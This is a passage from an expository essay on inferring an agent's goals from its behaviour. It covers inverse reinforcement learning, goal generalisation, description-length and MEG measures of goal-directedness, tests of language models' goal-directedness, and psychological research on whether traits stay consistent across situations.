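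Armstrong and colleagues instead gave the agent no reward in the new levels. Their method produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at an image illustrating each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for a version that pursued both candidates without asking anyone. The method belongs to a company that employed two of the researchers, and its details are proprietary, so others can't easily check the result. Still, it shows that an observer may need very little information once only two candidates remain.

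Finding the candidate goals is harder, because an agent may generalise from features that nobody thought to separate. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it was following the colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents tended to follow shape more than colour.

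Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes, some to seek one coloured shape and most to seek one and then another. They then tested each agent with every pair of 24 objects, half of which no agent had trained to seek. They used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and predicted that the agent would usually go to the object with the higher score. This was correct for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. An observer could therefore summarise an agent's choices in hundreds of new environments with a short list of scores, which is similar to the aim of inverse reinforcement learning.

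The values depended on the agent's whole history. After it had learned to seek a second object, features of the first kept some of their value. An observer who knew only the most recent training goal would therefore have made some wrong predictions.

### Choosing environments to narrow the candidates

Most early work on inverse reinforcement learning tried to infer a reward from behaviour in one fixed environment, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Amin and Singh asked what an observer could learn by choosing new environments for the same agent.

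In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, and the path sometimes passes through another square, $y$. The agent may want only $x$, or it may also like $y$ enough to pass through it when this doesn't make the path longer. The observer can test this by adding walls that change the distances to the squares. If the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, then $y$ has some value of its own, and the observer can use the distances to estimate how much.

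Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer might not know the reward. Representational unidentifiability comes from constant rewards and changes of unit. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environments observed so far do not distinguish between two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They prove that an observer who can choose any rules for moving between a fixed set of states can eliminate experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision.

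The proof describes a procedure. The observer first builds environments in which the agent can either stay in one state or move to another, which shows which of the two it prefers. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of states that could be the best. The same method finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. If the agent takes the gamble, the observer raises $\alpha$, and if it stays, the observer lowers it. At the point where the agent is indifferent,

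$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\max}.$$

The observer can run these searches for all the remaining states at once. With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 1,024 states, it takes 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 more to measure every other state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

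The inferred reward is still only correct up to a choice of zero and unit, and the method assumes that the agent's reward isn't constant. Amin and Singh argue that this ambiguity is superficial, since rewards that differ only in unit lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Their result is for rewards that depend on states. If rewards could depend on moves, behaviour also couldn't rule out the additions that Ng, Harada and Russell described, because they cancel in every environment with the same discount factor.

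An observer with less control over the environments can still learn a lot about an agent's goal. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10 by 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer could change the grid only by adding or removing walls. With a single environment, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 environments chosen to be informative, the largest error was about 0.27. With 25 randomly generated environments, the better of two methods had an error of about 0.97.

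### What the observer has to assume

The theorem applies only if the observer sees everything, the agent behaves optimally, its goal stays the same, and the observer can design the environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list similar assumptions and think they are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. These assumptions are not much more realistic for people.

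In the strongest version of the theorem, the observer sees the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Spectators at a football match, by contrast, see only one run of play, so they never find out what the winger would have done if the goalkeeper had slipped.

Mistakes also make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate to a goal square in simple grids described in text. Some grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed that every move was optimal would have to conclude that the model valued keys. The researchers treated the key as a distraction and argue for examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

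An observer can allow for mistakes by giving each action a probability that depends on how well it serves the goal, as in the corridor where agents sometimes step the wrong way. But then the observer has to know how skilled the agent is. A footballer who shoots wide may be a bad shot, or she may have taken a bribe. If she also shoots wide in training and in the park with her nephews, poor aim is the simpler explanation. Observing her in several environments can therefore help to distinguish her goal from her skill.

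Comparing environments is useful only if the goal stays the same between them. Nguyen's party guest wants to win during charades and stops caring when the game ends. An observer who assumed the same reward function during the game and the washing-up would find the guest inconsistent. Testing might also change the goal, since a person who notices that someone keeps changing their situation to see how they react may start trying to confuse the observer.

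Friends and spectators can rarely design environments, so they have to wait for an informative one to arise, such as a final that clashes with a wedding.

### From shared mazes to chess and football

In all these experiments, the environments share their states. A grid square is still the same square after the observer moves a wall, so evidence about its value carries over. Evidence can't carry over this way between chess and football, because they have no states in common.

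Let $R_c$ be a reward function for chess positions and $R_f$ one for states of a football match. The inequalities for the woman's chess involve only $R_c$, because no chess move leads to a state of a football match. Likewise, her football constrains only $R_f$. If three candidates for $R_c$ fit her chess and three for $R_f$ fit her football, all nine pairs fit her behaviour as a whole, and nothing she does in either game favours a pair with a common theme.

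To use one game as evidence about the other, the observer has to supply a common description of what happens in both. Let $f_E$ take each outcome of game $E$ to an item on some shared list, and let $r$ give each item a value. The reward for an outcome $s$ is then

$$R_E(s) = r(f_E(s)).$$

When the list is "win, draw, loss", this is the earlier formula $v(w_E(s))$, and both games provide evidence about the same three values. If we set the value of a win to 1 and a loss to 0, only the value of a draw is unknown, and Amin and Singh's gambles can measure it.

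Suppose the woman values results by the points they earn. As in the earlier example, she then prefers a certain draw to a 40 per cent chance of winning in chess but not in football. A draw would have to be worth more than 0.4 in chess and less than 0.4 in football. No single $r$ on the list "win, draw, loss" fits both, so an observer who used this list would conclude that she doesn't have quite the same goal in the two games.

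An observer who described each result by its share of the points for a win would reach the opposite conclusion. A draw would then be ½ in chess and ⅓ in football, and the rule $r(x) = x$ would fit everything she does. Whether the same behaviour shows one goal therefore depends on how the observer describes the outcomes.

A third game can help to decide between these descriptions. In a competition that gives no points for a draw, someone who cares about points should take any chance of winning over a certain draw, while someone who values draws for their own sake should sometimes prefer the draw. But the observer has to state the description before seeing the third game. An observer who can invent a new description after each game can always find one that makes the woman seem to pursue a single goal, for the same reason that anyone can combine unrelated objectives into a single function $U$.

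Amin and Singh's procedure can help choose between proposed descriptions of this kind, but it can't produce them. In the corridor, the observer had to think of the coin, the right end and the wall as possible goals before the experiments could distinguish them. For chess and football, "winning" is one such description, which people take from their language and the rules of the games.

### When the observer knows the goal

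Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has seen the results of all its options in one environment, and that the agent predicts these results correctly. The observer still can't tell which causal model of the world the agent is using, because different models can make the same predictions.

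The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, treatment A always works and B works half the time. Among the others, each treatment works for one patient in three. The system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure.

The system may not choose A, even though A seems the obvious choice, because the patients whose blood pressure was already good may differ from the rest in other ways, such as diet or exercise. In one model that fits all the data, A would now work for 80 per cent of patients and B for 20 per cent. In another that fits equally well, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. A system with the first model would choose A and a system with the second would choose B, although both have the goal of making their patients better.

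Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options. They derive an exact condition under which this is possible after a change like the second drug. Observing the agent in several environments helps, because fewer models fit all the data and the bounds on its preferences become tighter. But if the agent knows only that the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any option, no matter how much past behaviour is available.

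The bounds get looser if the agent has learned a substitute for the goal the observer has in mind. In the medical example, the system might pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured result. If the two agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measurement shows health, the observer still knows something about the system's preferences. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour doesn't constrain the system's choice in the new environment.

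Bellot and colleagues assume in their main results that the observer knows the agent's reward but has to allow for different beliefs about how the environment works, whereas Amin and Singh assume that the observer knows those beliefs and has to find the reward. Someone watching a friend take up a new sport usually has to guess at both, as with the beginner who headed for stalemate because she thought it was a win. Bellot and colleagues compare only environments described by the same variables, so an observer can't apply their bounds across chess and football without a common description either.

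### How people infer goals

People routinely guess each other's goals without solving inequalities. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether those guesses resemble this kind of calculation. They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible destinations, and asked how likely each destination was.

The researchers compared the answers with those of a model that expects the figure to take fairly efficient routes and works backwards from its path. The model uses Bayes's rule,

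$$P(G \mid \text{path}, E) \propto P(\text{path} \mid G, E)\, P(G),$$

where $G$ is a possible goal and $E$ is the maze. A detour around a wall is thus poor evidence that the figure wanted to go that way, but the same detour is good evidence if the wall has a gap that it could have used.

In one version of the model, the figure kept a single goal for the whole path, and in another, its goal could change along the way. The second version better predicted people's judgements as they watched, because people quickly revised their opinion when the figure turned towards something else. In this setting, they were willing to infer two successive goals when those explained the path better than one. The experiments support the idea that people's reasoning roughly matches the model for simple movements in a maze, where everyone can see the possible goals. They don't show how people decide that a chess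 move and a football tackle serve the same goal.

In *Attribution of Dispositional States by 12-Month-Olds*, Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom (2003) studied what infants infer across a small change of scene. Infants watched a cartoon in which a ball tried to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. In a new scene without the hill, the ball approached one of the two shapes. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when it approached the shape that had helped it, while five-month-olds looked about equally long either way. The researchers concluded that the older infants had understood the ball's goal on the hill and used it to interpret what the ball did in the new scene.

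The evidence for this conclusion is not very strong, because looking times are hard to interpret. An infant may look longer at something that makes sense or at something surprising. When Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom ran a similar test in 2007 with wooden figures, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the figure that had hindered it. The researchers took the longer looks as a sign of surprise, so opposite results have been used as evidence for much the same ability.

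The 2007 study also reported that infants themselves preferred to reach for the helper. ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, later tested this preference on a much larger scale and did not find it. This result is only indirect evidence about the 2003 study, because the project tested which figure the infants preferred, not which one they expected the climber to approach.

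## How general a goal can be before attributing it says nothing

The people who watched figures move through mazes had only a few destinations to choose from. An observer who may choose any goal at all can always find one that fits. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action, and define

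$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises $U$. This holds for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a list of random actions. Few people would say any of the three has a goal.

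$U$ is even more general than winning, since it covers chess, football and lying in bed. A woman who resigns on the first move of every game maximises her $U$, and so does one who plays on until she has lost her last pawn. Neither woman's friends can use her $U$ to predict her moves, because they would have to know the moves already to write it down.

Shah was arguing against people who conclude that a very intelligent system will look like a maximiser of expected utility, and therefore that it will pursue goals. They rely on several theorems suggesting that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a strategy that sometimes does worse than some alternative and never does better. Shah calls looking like an expected utility maximiser a "vacuous constraint", because every possible system satisfies it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts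 that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also defends a connection, while granting that any behaviour fits some utility function.

One way to give the claim some content is to restrict what a goal can be about. Suppose a woman swaps her chess set and a pound for a football, the football and a pound for a racket, and the racket and a pound for her old chess set. If she likes having money and cares only about what she owns at the end of the day, no ranking of the three objects explains her trades. But if she can also care about what happens during the day, perhaps she enjoys trading. Shah notes that the theory can be more interesting when it concerns states of the world at one time than when it concerns whole histories. But he thinks that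 utility functions over such states leave out things we care about. On Suits's analysis, winning at golf would be one of these things, because it depends on how the ball got into the hole.

Shah also treats an agent differently if it contains an explicit utility function. He expects such a function to be fairly simple, and simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. An observer who can't look inside the agent can still ask how simple a goal is and how much of the agent's behaviour it predicts.

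### Goals as patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether to attribute a goal to a system by whether doing so helps us predict its behavior. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. We could also treat the computer as wanting to win and knowing the rules, and work out what move it should make. Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as a level of explanation that people can use when a system is too complex for the other two.

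In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained how attributing a goal can be more than a convenient fiction. Suppose stray dots are scattered over a picture of black squares. Listing the colour of every dot would describe the picture, but describing the squares and listing the exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is really there if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. With too many stray dots, the list of exceptions gets so long that the pattern is gone. "She wants to win" is likewise a short description of many moves, and it can still hold if she makes some blunders.

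A short description doesn't have to mention a goal, though. "It twitches" predicts the constantly twitching robot perfectly, and "it wants to twitch" adds nothing to that prediction. An observer is justified in attributing a goal only if it lets them predict the behaviour more simply than the best description without one does.

### The price of a shared goal

We can score a hypothesis in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The score is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to record the behaviour given that hypothesis. An event that the observer expected with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to record. Under the minimum description length principle, statisticians prefer the hypothesis with the lowest total.

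Suppose an observer sees a woman make 40 moves in each of several board games, with eight legal moves at every turn. Without any idea of what she is after, the observer needs 3 bits for each move, or 120 for each game. Now suppose the observer can work out which move is best for winning, and she plays it nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The average price of a move falls to

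$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{7}{0.1} \approx 0.75 \text{ bits},$$

or 30 bits for each game.

Stating the goal also takes bits. Suppose, for illustration, that stating the general goal "win" takes 30 bits, plus 4 bits for each game to point to the part of the rules that defines a win. Stating a separate objective for each game, such as "checkmate", takes 20 bits per game. "She does whatever she does" takes no bits. The rules of the games don't add to the bit count of any hypothesis, because the observer needs them anyway to know which moves are legal.

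| Games seen | One shared goal | A goal for each game | "Whatever she does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 240 |
| 3 | 132 | 150 | 360 |
| 10 | 370 | 500 | 1,200 |

After one game, the observer does best to say that she wants checkmate. With two games, the shared goal is cheaper by 2 bits, and its advantage grows by 16 bits with each further game. If the shared goal takes $G$ bits to state and $r$ more for each game, and a separate objective takes $c$, then the shared goal is the cheaper of the two when the number of games $n$ satisfies

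$$n > \frac{G}{c - r}.$$

The number of moves doesn't appear in this formula because both hypotheses predict the same moves. As we saw in the discussion of Kim, watching a thousand more chess games wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

The condition also depends on the rules being available. If the observer had to spell out what winning means in every game, $r$ would rise to about 20, and the shared goal would never be worth attributing. The same problem arises with a man who wants to win at life. His friends have to find out that he means getting rich, and once they know this, they can't predict anything more about him from the fact that he wants to win.

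A shared goal can be worth stating even when separate goals are not. Suppose the woman is a weak player who finds the best move only 40 per cent of the time, and the observer sees 40 moves of each of four games. Knowing her objective in a game saves about 14 bits in describing her moves. Each separate objective takes 20 bits to state, so listing her moves directly takes fewer bits. But the shared goal takes 46 bits to state and saves 55 over the four games. With 100 moves of each game, the separate objectives would also save more bits than they take to state.

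The shared goal can also do worse than having no hypothesis. If she plays one game at random, an observer who expects her to find the best move nine times in ten needs about 215 bits to record it, 95 more than a plain list. The hypothesis "she does whatever she does" takes 120 bits for that game and 120 for her most brilliant win. Shah's $U$ doesn't improve on this, because the observer has to write all 40 moves into the part of $U$ that covers the game. The 120 bits are then used to state the goal instead of to record the moves.

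A goal can be general because it applies to many situations or because it allows almost any action, and only the second kind of generality makes it empty. Winning applies to thousands of games, but in each position it favours only a few moves. If a goal leaves $j$ of the eight moves open at each turn, and the player picks among them at random, each move takes $\log_2 j$ bits to specify. Over a game, a goal that leaves two moves open saves 80 bits, one that leaves four open saves 40, and one that leaves all eight open saves nothing. "She wants to have a pleasant evening" might leave six open, which would save about 17 bits. If that goal takes 20 bits to state, it isn't worth stating on the evidence of one game.

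The number of bits needed to state a goal depends on the language. In a community with a short word for "checkmate at chess and wet socks at football", stating that goal would take few bits. An observer who changes languages can always add a dictionary, so the change alters the length of any hypothesis by no more than a fixed number of bits. With enough games, that fixed number stops mattering, but with two or three it could easily outweigh the 2 bits in the table.

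### Goal-directedness as prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalise Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. On their measure, a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function.

To make the prediction, they need to know how an agent with a given utility function would behave, including one that isn't very good at getting what it wants. For every average utility that is possible in the environment, they take the policy that achieves this average and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness is measured by entropy, so they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$,

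$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ ranges over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when making a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The policies $\pi^{*}$ are the maximally random ones. The formula measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's decisions than a uniform guess does.

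In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting random policy gives each action $d$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(d)}$, where $u(d)$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ represents skill. With $\beta = \log 2$, this policy also chooses the cheese with probability 0.8, and the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, they are about 0.28 and 1. The woman who finds the best of eight moves nine times in ten would score 2.25 bits per move, which is what the observer saved before subtracting the bits needed to state her goal.

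Multiplying the utilities by 100 doesn't change the score, and neither does reversing them. A woman who always manages to lose to a child is therefore just as goal-directed with respect to winning as one who always wins. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable, because neither result is likely to be an accident, but they also give a version in which agents that do worse than chance get negative scores.

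MEG has to exclude utilities like Shah's $U$, because if utilities can depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the goal depend only on chosen variables, such as the squares of a grid, and not on actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative, because the text consists of the model's actions.

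One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. As the agent was made to choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero, both for the reward function it was given and for the best utility function found with a small neural network.

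In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and examined the best policy for each size. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying, and the score for the true reward function fell. The score for the best utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which strongly fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those. An observer who relied on the higher score would have attributed a narrower goal than the one the researchers used to compute the policy. Similarly, a chess player who would accept any kind of win could seem to want only checkmate if all her opponents happened to let her checkmate them.

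A theorem in the paper shows that this is a general problem for shared goals. If an agent's decisions affect one variable only through another, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. A chess player's moves affect whether she wins only through how the game ends, meaning the final position, a resignation or a loss on time. So MEG can't be higher for the result than for the ending. This remains true if we put chess and football into one model, because any utility function over wins and losses is also a utility function over endings. MEG has no penalty for using the more detailed function, so a goal doesn't score higher for being shared across games.

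The comparison in bits does give credit for this, because every detail the observer specifies adds bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as another way to avoid triviality, but their own measure, MEG, has no such penalty. They also warn that MEG describes behaviour in the situations the agent meets and can change if those situations change, so an agent that scores high at chess may not score high at football.

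### Performance and capability

MEG doesn't distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that is trying and isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. Let $R$ be the reward function for a task. Let $V$ be the total reward that the agent earns on average, $V_{\text{random}}$ the average from acting at random, and $V_{\text{able}}$ the best average that an agent with the same capabilities could earn. Goal-directedness is then

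$$\mathrm{GD}_R = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If it reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A clumsy agent would still score 1 if it did its best.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, using four tasks:

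- In Information Gathering, the model measures blocks with an unreliable instrument and builds the tallest two-block tower it can.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the two towers, while random errors change some of its actions and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.
- The Combined task adds the unreliable measurements to all this.

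To estimate each model's capabilities, they tested it on the parts of each task separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those separate tests.

Most models fell short of using their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but these two scored very highly on it because they built towers as well during the larger task as when building was the only task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash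 to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model that depends only partly on the task. The evidence comes from one simple environment and from models released in early 2025 or before, and the researchers would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

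Even that would not show that a model has one goal in all of them. The formula takes the reward $R$ as given, and $R$ changes with the task. A model that scores 0.9 at building tall towers and 0.9 at building equal ones uses its abilities to a similar extent in both, but the formula doesn't measure whether it has the same goal in both. A conscientious gardener might prune roses and fill in tax forms with equal care, even though the two tasks have no common aim. The robot with separate programs for chess and football could score 1 at both.

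One could answer that the models share the goal of doing what the prompt asks, much as a player might want to win whatever game they are playing. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions can be fully seen only if its goal is defined to include the instruction. But the models would get the same scores if training had given them many separate habits of building and measuring, all about equally strong. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing something else, such as a short answer, and Everitt and colleagues note that training may have encouraged this.

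### Winning, or winning by a margin

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score reveals how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score. (They raise separate objections to looking for goals inside a network.)

One example of the granularity problem is a tennis player who may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it in less than a certain time. More generally, if the propositions $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ describe one goal, we can always add $p_{n+1}$ and ask whether the agent wants that too. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

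The comparison in bits can settle some of these questions. Suppose a footballer often has to choose between attacking and defending when her team is one goal ahead near the end of a match. An observer who thinks she just wants to win expects her to defend nine times in ten, and one who thinks she wants to win by two goals expects her to attack nine times in ten. Each time she attacks, the second observer needs about 3.2 fewer bits than the first to record her choice. If adding the words "by two goals" takes 5 bits, two attacks save more than that. The observers have to check that attacking wasn't also the safer choice, as it would be if the referee had sent off two opponents.

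If she never leads by one near the end, the goal of winning and the goal of winning by a wide margin may predict all the same moves. The first takes fewer words to state, which is a reason to use it but not evidence that she would be content with a narrow win. MEG doesn't score the shorter goal higher, because it has no penalty for length. The measure from Everitt and colleagues doesn't show which goal she has either. It gives one score if $R$ rewards a win and another if $R$ rewards the margin, and both scores are correct.

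Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases where a measure seems to fail altogether. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so all its strategies are equally good, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without qualification, the definition implies that every agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

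MacDermott and colleagues can reply that they proved the opposite. If an agent can't affect a utility function, its MEG for that function is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the proof, but observe that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't after cheese. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Suppose the organisers have cancelled a chess match without telling the players. A woman who plays her best can't affect the official result, so her MEG for winning is 0, although she is trying to win. MEG depends on what her moves would achieve, not on what she thinks they would achieve. To find out what she wants, an observer has to watch her in a match that counts, just as one could put cheese in the grid to find out whether the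 mouse is after it.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If the model includes only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is 0 again. If it also includes when the mouse gets there, or from which side, the mouse affects something, and the score could be higher. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how we choose to describe the world, and the measure doesn't determine that choice. They suggest that accounting for capabilities might in theory help with such cases. But when every policy earns the same reward, the formula from Everitt and colleagues gives $0/0$, which is undefined.

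Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents may matter more for chess and football. MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that. A model that includes all this reasoning quickly becomes too large to compute. An observer of a chess match can avoid the problem by treating the opponent as part of the environment, with a fixed way of playing. The resulting score applies to one player against one opponent, and it may change when the opponent learns from her games.

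The measures still aren't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables, the rival hypotheses and how much to penalise hypotheses that take longer to state will get the same number from the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to make such assumptions prominent and to use the methods only where they are appropriate, but they don't call the measures misguided. They also read Dennett as allowing several equally valid interpretations of one agent, as long as each predicts well in its own context. For example, a coach deciding whether to leave the woman on the pitch at one–nil needs to know if she cares about the margin, but a friend wondering whether she would enjoy a game of draughts doesn't.

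## How consistent people's aims are across situations

A friend who guesses that the woman would enjoy draughts because she likes to win at chess assumes that people carry something over from one activity to another. Psychologists have argued about this assumption since the 1920s, but they have mostly studied traits, such as honesty or aggressiveness, rather than goals. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way more or less than other people do.

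### Opportunities to cheat

Many American teachers in the 1920s believed that a child who learned to be honest in class would also be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this on 10,865 pupils, each of whom spent about four hours on the tests (Fairchild, 2006). The tests included 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. Other tests gave the pupils a chance to lie or steal.

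In one classroom test, the pupils answered vocabulary questions and the researchers copied their answers. At a later lesson, the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work unsupervised. The researchers compared the marked papers with the copies. In another test, the pupils had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of solving one version three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a numbered box of puzzles with a dime in it and checked which boxes came back without the dime.

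Hartshorne and May published the results in 1928 and concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. A child who cheated on a test was only modestly more likely than others to cheat at a game. They thought that conduct depends mainly on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the behaviour implies. They remarked that many boys have one vocabulary for Sunday school, another for the dinner table and a third for the alley.

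Hartshorne and May's conclusion is about honesty, and a child can be honest at some times and dishonest at others in pursuit of a single aim. A boy who badly wants good marks, for example, might change his answers on a vocabulary test but not steal a dime from a box. Hartshorne and May did not claim to have ruled this out, and wrote in the second volume of their studies that "the problem of motivation is not irrelevant, but it is another problem."

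### One act and the average of many

Later researchers usually measured consistency by ranking people on how much they showed some behaviour in one situation, ranking them again in another, and calculating the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means people's scores in the two situations match perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means scores in one don't help predict scores in the other. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report that psychologists of all persuasions now accept that the average correlation between situations is low but above zero.

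Walter Mischel had made these low correlations notorious in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He later recalled that investigators who failed to predict what people did in particular situations usually blamed their tests, but he came to doubt the theory behind the tests (Mischel, 2009). If behaviour really does vary that much between situations, a better questionnaire can improve predictions only so far. Some readers took him to mean that people have no consistent personalities at all, which he later said was a misunderstanding.

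Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should average each person's behaviour over many occasions before comparing people. A single act depends on many passing influences, such as a headache or a broken pencil, and these tend to cancel out in an average. If $r$ is the typical correlation between two single situations, then the correlation between two averages, each over $n$ situations, is

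$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

If measurements from two single situations correlated at $r = 0.2$, for example, averages over five situations would correlate at 0.56, and averages over 20 at 0.83. The same people would look inconsistent to a researcher who compared single situations and very consistent to one who compared averages.

In Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, a study of everyday feelings, 42 subjects completed reports on 3,512 randomly sampled occasions, or about 84 each. Single responses were seldom highly consistent between situations, but average levels tended to be. A later article, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concludes that both sides of that debate were right. Traits are poor predictors of what someone does at a given moment but good predictors of how they typically act over a long period.

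Averaging helps less with the woman's two games than these figures might suggest. A researcher has to average over 20 different situations to get from 0.2 to 0.83. Watching her play 20 chess matches removes the effect of her headaches but may still reveal little about her football, as with Kim's jade.

Averaging a person's behaviour can also hide important differences between situations. A woman who tries very hard at chess and barely tries at football might have the same average effort as one who tries moderately hard at both. Mischel and Shoda compare such averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone who studied only climate averages would learn little about why the weather changes.

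### If this situation, then this behaviour

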